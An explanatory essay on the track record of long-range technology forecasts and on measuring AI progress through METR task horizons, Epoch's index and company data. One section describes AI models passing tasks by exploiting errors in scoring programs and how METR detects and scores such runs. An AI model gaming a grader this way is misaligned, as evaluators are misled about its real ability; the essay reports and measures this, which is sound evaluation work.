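These cases are famous because the predictions failed, so we can't use them to judge how well experts predict technology. Suppose experts make 10,000 predictions and a magazine wants the ten silliest. If 1% of the predictions are absurdly wrong, the editor has 100 to choose from, and if 20% are, she has 2,000. Her article will look much the same either way.

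Successful forecasts attract less attention than failed ones, even when the same people made both. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Those projections are less well known than the underestimates of solar power.

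In his sentence about electricity, Strauss also predicted that the next generation would fly at great speed with little danger and live far longer. Air travel did become much faster and safer, and Americans now live about nine years longer on average than in 1954, so lifespans at least moved in the direction he predicted. In 1809 the engineer George Cayley wrote that people would one day travel by air more safely than by water, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. His letter is much less entertaining than Wilbur Wright's confession, which appears in the same collection.

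Editors can also select successful predictions. TechRadar's *Ridiculous tech predictions from 1990s business magazines that actually came true* collects old forecasts that turned out well, and someone who read only that article might think business journalists had remarkable foresight.

Whether people remember a failed forecast depends partly on what happened to the technology. A claim that people would never fly is funny, and so memorable, because flying is now common, but few people remember confident forecasts about inventions that came to nothing. The forecast that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter" is an exception, partly because opponents of nuclear power have good reason to keep repeating it. Famous failures may therefore make forecasters seem more pessimistic about technology than they were.

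Retelling also makes the predictions look worse. People leave out the *New York Times*'s condition about materials and Strauss's statement that he was speaking only for himself, and they credit Newcomb with a sentence nobody can find in his work. Even a fair sample of predictions would be misleading if the compiler took the wording from books of quotations.

The cases are still useful for finding weak steps in an argument, but they don't support a general rule such as "be bolder about technology". A reader who had learned from Newcomb's mistake to trust inventors might easily have believed Strauss in 1954. Newcomb's warning that past wonders do not prove that everything is possible would have been more useful to that reader. To find out how often such forecasts fail, a researcher has to choose them before looking at the outcomes, and include the dull ones.

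## How accurate long-range forecasts have been when counted

Several researchers have scored every item they could check in whole lists of old forecasts, including the dull ones. Depending on the list, between 14% and 76% of long-range technology forecasts turned out to be right. Much of this variation arises because the researchers defined success differently.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

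In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel score the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 plainly wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

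About 45 of the 100 passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

The rule was strict because one judge's score could make a forecast fail. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Such splits were likely when the wording was vague. For example, the judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

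Kahn and Wiener got 45 of their 100 forecasts right, far fewer than they seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected 90 to 95 of the items to happen, though it might mean only that they gave most of them a good chance. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83%. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 100 events, of which 45 happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

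### Forecasts with a date

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) drew on a collection of about 300 forecasts to check whether events happened at about the predicted time. It allowed an error of 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction, so a 1990 forecast that a technology would appear in 2000 would count as correct if the technology appeared between 1997 and 2003.

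Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the results by horizon. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The timing error allowed grows with the horizon, reaching six years either way for a twenty-year forecast, so a fixed margin of error cannot explain the drop. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

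Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger count of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments, the United Nations and research institutes. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins could check 435 of them, and 152 of these (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule.

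This time accuracy did not fall as the horizon lengthened. Forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, more than twice the 14% in the earlier study, although the same firm gathered the data for both studies and used the same rule. The choice of documents therefore matters a great deal, and neither figure is a dependable estimate for long-range technology forecasts in general.

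Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, forecasts from models 38%, scenarios 30%, and expert opinion 16%. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The trend forecasts came from three documents with very different success rates: 68% for one by NASA, about 43% for a UN report on urban population, and 20% for a UN report on farming. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effects of the authors, the subject or the period.

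The claim that every method beat an uninformed guess is weaker still. Mullins estimated that a random guess at the date would succeed 21% of the time, while expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time after the removal of a few extreme failures. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether its results were bad enough to reject that assumption. The experts' ten successes in 58 forecasts were not bad enough, but they don't show that the experts did better than chance. Trend forecasts succeeded far more than 21% of the time, though Muehlhauser is not convinced that 21% is a sensible estimate for a random guess.

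Mullins reports that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. That result covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had already happened. If someone predicted a technology for 2000 and it still does not exist, the forecast was too optimistic, but its error in years cannot be calculated, so the comparison excludes it.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, giving partial credit when a forecast was partly right. The average score was 0.76.

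Their rule was much easier to satisfy than the 30% rule. A technology had to exist by 2020, in any country, as a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use. A 1995 forecast that a missile would exist in 2020 would pass this rule if the missile appeared in 1998, but it would fail the 30% rule.

Some of their other choices probably lowered the score. They turned cautious statements into flat predictions, including statements that a technology might be possible if research went well. They also included contradictory forecasts, which made a perfect score impossible. One author expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected airborne lasers that could destroy aircraft.

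| Count | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Part of a set of about 300 | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20 to 30 | Technology exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

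Kott and Perconti also judged the same forecasts by looser standards. They found that 81% were at least half right and 89% had pointed to research that was still active and promising. They concluded that long-term technology forecasts can be quite accurate.

However, they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, and they call this a serious limitation. An army may correctly predict many new devices and still lose a war because of one it missed.

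### Why computing did better

The studies agree that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. In Albright's count, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain the difference from their data.

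Albright suggested that steady trends were responsible. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and forecasters could extend those trends.

Rapid growth makes many other mistakes less costly. Suppose a forecaster underestimates by a factor of four how powerful a computer must be before offices find it useful. If computing power doubles every two years, she will be wrong about the date by four years. If it doubled every 35 years, as ferry traffic does at 2% growth, the same mistake would put her wrong by 70 years. In general,

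error in the date = error in the required level (in logarithms) ÷ growth rate (in logarithms per year)

The growth rate must also hold steady for fast growth to correct a forecaster's errors. Governments measure their economies carefully, yet only 17 of the 91 economic forecasts that Mullins checked succeeded, the worst result of any subject. Many of these forecasts were about the growth rate itself, such as whether world output would rise by an average of 3.5% a year in the 1990s, so forecasters could not rely on fast growth to correct their errors.

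The forecasts about computing may also have been easier. Large companies already used computers in 1967, but nobody had put a person into hibernation. None of the studies measured how steady each trend was before the forecast and compared that with the forecast's accuracy. Steady trends are a plausible explanation, and it is more credible because three separate studies found the same pattern, but Kott and Perconti are right that the reasons remain far from obvious.

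### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely it was, as a probability, that Pakistan, Sweden or Libya would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and other border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last of them came due in 2022.

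Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of these were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in border disputes. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score from giving every country the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | True base rate |
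|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. When the specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for the others.

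Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. In 25-year forecasts, they gave a 37% probability to the border changes that happened, slightly less than the 41% that other forecasters gave.

All the scores get worse at longer horizons, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had come true after five years, and 12% had after 25. Comparing each score with the base-rate score allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was roughly a third lower than the base-rate error at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was about two-thirds lower at ten years and still half lower at 25.

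The result for nuclear weapons depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The statistical tests treated 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, but someone who had worried about the right three countries would look skilful across many of them. The border changes overlap too, since three of the nine involved Ethiopia.

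Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The study is good evidence that useful 25-year forecasts are possible on at least one subject. One explanation they discuss for the difference between the subjects is that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what it takes to move a border. That is sensible, but it remains a guess because there are only two subjects to compare.

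They also found an error that is peculiar to long horizons. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years did not raise their later estimates by this much. They seem to have started from the five-year figure and adjusted it too little. Tetlock and colleagues don't think an expected fall in risk explains the forecasts for 1997 to 2022, though a forecaster might have good reason to expect one in other cases.

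### What a success rate leaves out

Most old forecasts are harder to score than Tetlock's. In 2019, Muehlhauser searched for records of long-range forecasting and concluded that they were difficult to learn much from.

Vague wording was one obstacle to scoring the forecasts. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet might satisfy this, but the date it did so depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Mullins's team had similar trouble with the RAND report, which predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had fit that description since 1942, so the team assumed it must have misunderstood the forecast.

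Most of the forecasts also lacked probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident.

A success rate also means little without a baseline. In 1980 the US government's *Global 2000* report predicted that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Extending the growth rate of the early 1970s, just under 2% a year, would have given about 6.6 billion. The experts did better than that, but not by as much as their small error might suggest. Most old forecasts, such as one about human hibernation, have no baseline, because there is no trend to extend and nobody recorded what other informed people expected.

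### Is the record of futurists fine or dismal?

Without a baseline, people can draw opposite conclusions from similar records. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for being right about the future, and Arb scored only predictions from their non-fiction. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

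| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or nearly right | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the more generous percentages. He was impressed by Asimov, found Clarke solid but harder to judge, and thought Heinlein's record was bad. He concluded that the three had done about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who had not tried very hard. He uses this to argue that today's more careful forecasts about advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously.

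How ambiguous predictions are counted matters most when there are few predictions. Arb found ten predictions by Asimov that were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. Five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous, so his success rate was 83% if the ambiguous ones are excluded and 50% if they are counted as wrong. Judgement also affects cases that look clear. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but that a manned expedition would be "in the works". Arb marked this as right, but a stricter judge could object that in 2014 NASA had long-range plans for such an expedition but no scheduled mission.

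Critics who score more strictly have called the record of futurists dismal. The largest disagreement is over the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An admirer credited him with getting 86% of 147 predictions right, including some that were off by a year or two, while a critic who went through the list behind that claim put the figure at 7%. The two could hardly disagree that much about what had happened, so the difference must come mainly from how much credit they gave to predictions that were vague, late or only partly true. In the assessments Karnofsky cites, which fall in between, about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

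The two sides also chose different people, with Karnofsky taking three novelists and the critic starting from a list of well-known futurists, many of whom had built careers on bold predictions. The critic found better records among people with deep knowledge of one industry, but had picked them from memory, which makes the comparison with the futurists less reliable.

Karnofsky wants to know whether people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, whereas the critic wants to know whether to trust futurists' methods, such as assuming that every exponential trend will continue. A success rate of 45% is encouraging for Karnofsky's purpose, but poor for someone relying on a particular forecast whose author claimed near-certainty. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, so the two disagree less than it first appears. He also concedes that there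 is no clear benchmark for "fine". Arb did rate how difficult each prediction had been, but only decades later, when it is hard to ignore what happened next.

### Why long-range forecasters stay overconfident

A forecaster can correct her overconfidence only if she finds out how often she is wrong. Suppose she is right 70% of the time when she claims to be 90% sure. After ten results, she would typically have seven right. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time, so she could reasonably blame bad luck. After twenty results, she would typically have fourteen right, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

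A weather forecaster can collect twenty results in three weeks. Someone who makes one twenty-year forecast every year from the age of 30 will get her first result at 50 and her twentieth at 69. Making all twenty in the same year would help much less than it seems, because forecasts covering the same two decades would not be independent. She may also have changed her methods by the time the results arrive, in which case she will learn little from them about her newer forecasts.

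Long-range forecasters rarely have much reason to find out how accurate their forecasts were. A confident book about the future can sell well when it comes out, and its author may have retired before anyone can test its predictions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who wrote or funded even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

Practising on questions whose answers are soon known might improve long-range forecasts. Many of Muehlhauser's colleagues have done this, but nobody can yet show that it makes their forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead better calibrated. Feedback also doesn't always correct overconfidence, as Kahneman's army evaluators showed.

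For some events, a forecaster learns very little even after waiting 25 years. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better score. But even if the risk had been as high as 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years would have been 28%. If someone had used a nuclear weapon by 2007, the other forecasters would have scored better, even though the specialists' reasoning in 1997 would have been the same.

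## What the data on AI progress can and cannot support

People who forecast AI progress get feedback much sooner than Tetlock's nuclear specialists did, because companies release new models every few months and organisations such as METR test them. But forecasters lack a long series of consistent measurements. METR's record of task horizons goes back only to 2019, and METR has had to revise and extend its tasks as the models improved.

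### From test results to a task horizon

METR's January 2026 version of the measure uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and, for each task, takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. An AI model attempts each task about six times, and a program marks the results.

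METR fits a curve to each model's results to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, and *t* is the time a human needs to complete the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by β. The 50% task horizon is the length at which the odds are even, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β.

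Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. Its odds are 2 to 1 on eight-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. The two horizons are roughly METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely among tasks of that length. When GPT-5 attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with an expected 60% if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts at one task therefore add little information. The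 228 tasks also belong to only 79 families of similar tasks, so a thousand runs provide far fewer than a thousand independent results.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of how much longer tasks would have to be for the model to usually fail. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

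More tasks make the estimates more precise. When METR's task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. With 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times the central estimate.

The trend changed when METR changed its set of tasks. METR reports that the new set lowered the task horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of the newest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same AI models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over ten years, the faster rate would give a task horizon more than fifty times as long as the slower one.

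### Estimated human times

METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times across the whole set of tasks are experts' estimates.

If METR overestimates the length of long tasks, recent growth will look faster than it is. Suppose its estimates are correct up to four hours but twice the true time at 16 hours. A model series that seems to go from four hours to 16 in eight months has really gone from four to eight, so its doubling time is eight months instead of four. The long-run trend would hardly change, because there are about 15 doublings between GPT-2's horizon of a second or two and 16 hours, and correcting the error removes only one of them. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original research, says that a colleague raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

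Other choices mostly affect the level. Human times vary so much that an ordinary average would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter, because some people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. But its testers are new to the material, so they take longer than someone who works with the code every day. With a doubling about every four months, a 25% error in the level equals about six weeks of growth.

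Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human testers are a small, biased sample of its staff's peers, and that its tasks are contrived. The first objection matters less for the growth rate, because testers who are uniformly too fast or too slow shift every time horizon by the same factor. The second is harder to answer, because METR accepts that its tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes. Steady growth on METR's tasks need not mean equally steady growth on ordinary work.

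### Curve fitting and cheating

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks affect estimates for much shorter ones. If a model improves only on the longest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter. Kwa points out that this can lower the model's 80% horizon even though the model has not got worse at any task.

Mistakes in curve fitting also affect horizon estimates. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a METR note on modelling assumptions from the same month. This is small compared with the usual 95% interval, which extends by a factor of two or more in each direction.

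An AI model can also pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The rule they use can substantially change the model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks and passes 50, ten of them by cheating. Suppose also that its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, and that cheating affects the odds equally at every length. Its 50% time horizon is then 16 hours if the cheating runs count as passes, 12.8 hours if they are excluded, and about 10.7 hours if they count as failures.

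| Treatment of the ten cheating runs | Passes and failures | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 50 and 50 | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 40 and 50 | 12.8 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40 and 60 | 10.7 hours |

No rule for scoring tasks on which a model cheated is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also affects the estimated growth rate.

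### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time *t* makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing log₂ *t* with a flexible curve that could rise at different speeds but never fall. They fitted it to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

Tasks of about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of about two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

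Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. The flexible curve predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The two methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models, so the study does not suggest that METR's recent horizons are badly wrong.

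Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's general ability on these tasks, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's straight line may therefore describe ability better than it describes hours. This is good evidence that ability on such tasks has improved steadily, but it makes long extrapolations in hours less reliable.

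The relationship between AI ability and time horizon could change again on tasks longer than any in the set. If a one-month task is little harder for AI than a one-week task, a small improvement in ability will greatly lengthen the horizon. If difficulty rises with task length much faster than expected, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. Results on tasks of up to 30 hours can't show which of these will happen.

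The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite one study on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically useful tasks, both of which found little relationship between human time and AI success. Where METR could calculate horizons, they differed greatly between fields. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

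### Tests that become too easy or contain mistakes

Most AI tests produce much shorter series than METR's. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual pattern. Researchers publish a test, AI models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers replace it with a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. A forecaster in 2013 could have extrapolated scores on a speech recognition test two years ahead, but not predicted from them that reading comprehension would start improving quickly after 2016. By 2018, AI models had beaten humans on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

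Faulty questions can make progress appear to stop even earlier. Suppose the official answer key is wrong on 5% of a test's questions, so a perfect model scores 95%. A model that gets 10% of the remaining questions wrong scores 85.5%, and a successor that gets 1% of them wrong scores 94.1%. Another tenfold reduction in mistakes raises the score to only 94.9%, which looks like a plateau.

Faulty tasks are common enough to matter. When METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and revised 53. Most of these had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on, or had errors in their marking programs. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model could not score 99%.

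Scores can also rise faster than overall ability. Kwa notes that developers train AI models extensively on tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest tasks to put in a test. A model can therefore become very good at these tasks without improving as much at work that is hard to mark.

METR put three sets of tasks on one scale so it wouldn't have to start a new series each time a test became too easy. The easiest set contained 66 steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, and the hardest contained problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The scale let METR compare models released over six years, but METR must keep adding longer tasks. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, doubling the length of the longest task keeps the scale useful for only another four months.

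### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take humans far longer to complete and tasks that were more open-ended. The human times for the new long tasks are again estimates. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

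Newsroom America, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models released since 2023.

Some of the open-ended tasks required judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, AI models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

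These results fit the way developers train AI models. A computer can check at once whether a program runs or a calculation is correct, so developers can train a model on such tasks millions of times. But it may take months to find out whether a choice of research topic was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that the weak results did not surprise him.

Two tasks tested at one time cannot show how quickly judgement is improving. METR would need results from several generations of models to estimate a rate, and the scores would still depend on human opinions, which vary more than the output of a marking program.

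### What a combined index repairs

Combining many tests into one index also lengthens the record. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty.

The ferry company could use the same method when all its recruits have learned to tie ten knots. Suppose Ana scores 80% on the knot test and 20% on a harder test of splicing rope, while Ben takes only the splicing test and scores 50%. Ana's odds are 4 to 1 on knots and 1 to 4 on splicing, so the knot test is easier by a factor of 16 in the odds. Ben's odds are even on splicing, which implies odds of 16 to 1 on knots, or a score of 94%. The company can therefore compare recruits who took different tests.

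The method needs some recruits with middling scores on both tests. If everyone who took both had scored 100% on knots, the company couldn't tell how much harder splicing was. The calculation also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. A recruit with strong fingers and no patience might be much better at one than the other, and then Ben's estimated score would be wrong.

The growth rate of an AI index depends on its mix of tests. Anthropic's own index rose faster than Epoch's in early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation, but his best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics had more influence on the top of Epoch's. An index point also has no obvious meaning outside the index. Epoch gives up METR's familiar unit, hours of human work, so that it can combine many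 more tests.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. This doesn't show whether growth will keep accelerating, because reasoning models may have caused a one-time increase in the rate.

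TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days. The match is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the index with METR's results.

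### Test tasks and real work

In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI completes real tasks inside their companies. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these with estimates based on tests. He puts the 80% task horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

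Part of the gap comes from different definitions of human time. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a three- to fourfold gap remains, which is about eight months of growth at recent rates. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, given how slowly OpenAI's 80% horizon grew after June, in which case it would not close in eight months.

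However, the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that growth depends heavily on the standard used. OpenAI estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight.

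METR's formula turns these figures into rough task horizons, if the two groups count as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% task horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% task horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests. The 80% horizon, however, grew by less than a third in seven months. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

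The 80% figures are fragile because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Even so, the calculation shows how Naam and the people he criticizes could both be right about growth. A researcher who can easily check the results may find an agent useful even if it succeeds only half the time. For work that is hard to check or where failure has serious consequences, an 80% success rate may not be enough.

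OpenAI's figures measure what happens when its own researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. The success rate will understate progress if they assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. OpenAI also has to estimate how long a task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, so its data are less controlled than METR's, though more realistic.

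Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which a single horizon does not show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the software that serves models to users. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to translate a test horizon directly into hours of company work. It is weaker evidence about long-run growth, because Google's data cover only one period and OpenAI's cover less than a year.

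### Anthropic's faster year

METR's study of Anthropic came closest to measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result was that Anthropic's index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic had previously reported an estimate of 1.7 times, and Zvi explains that it rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that there were three of these models, all better than any available to the public. Someone who forecasts only from public releases may therefore notice a change in the growth rate some months late.

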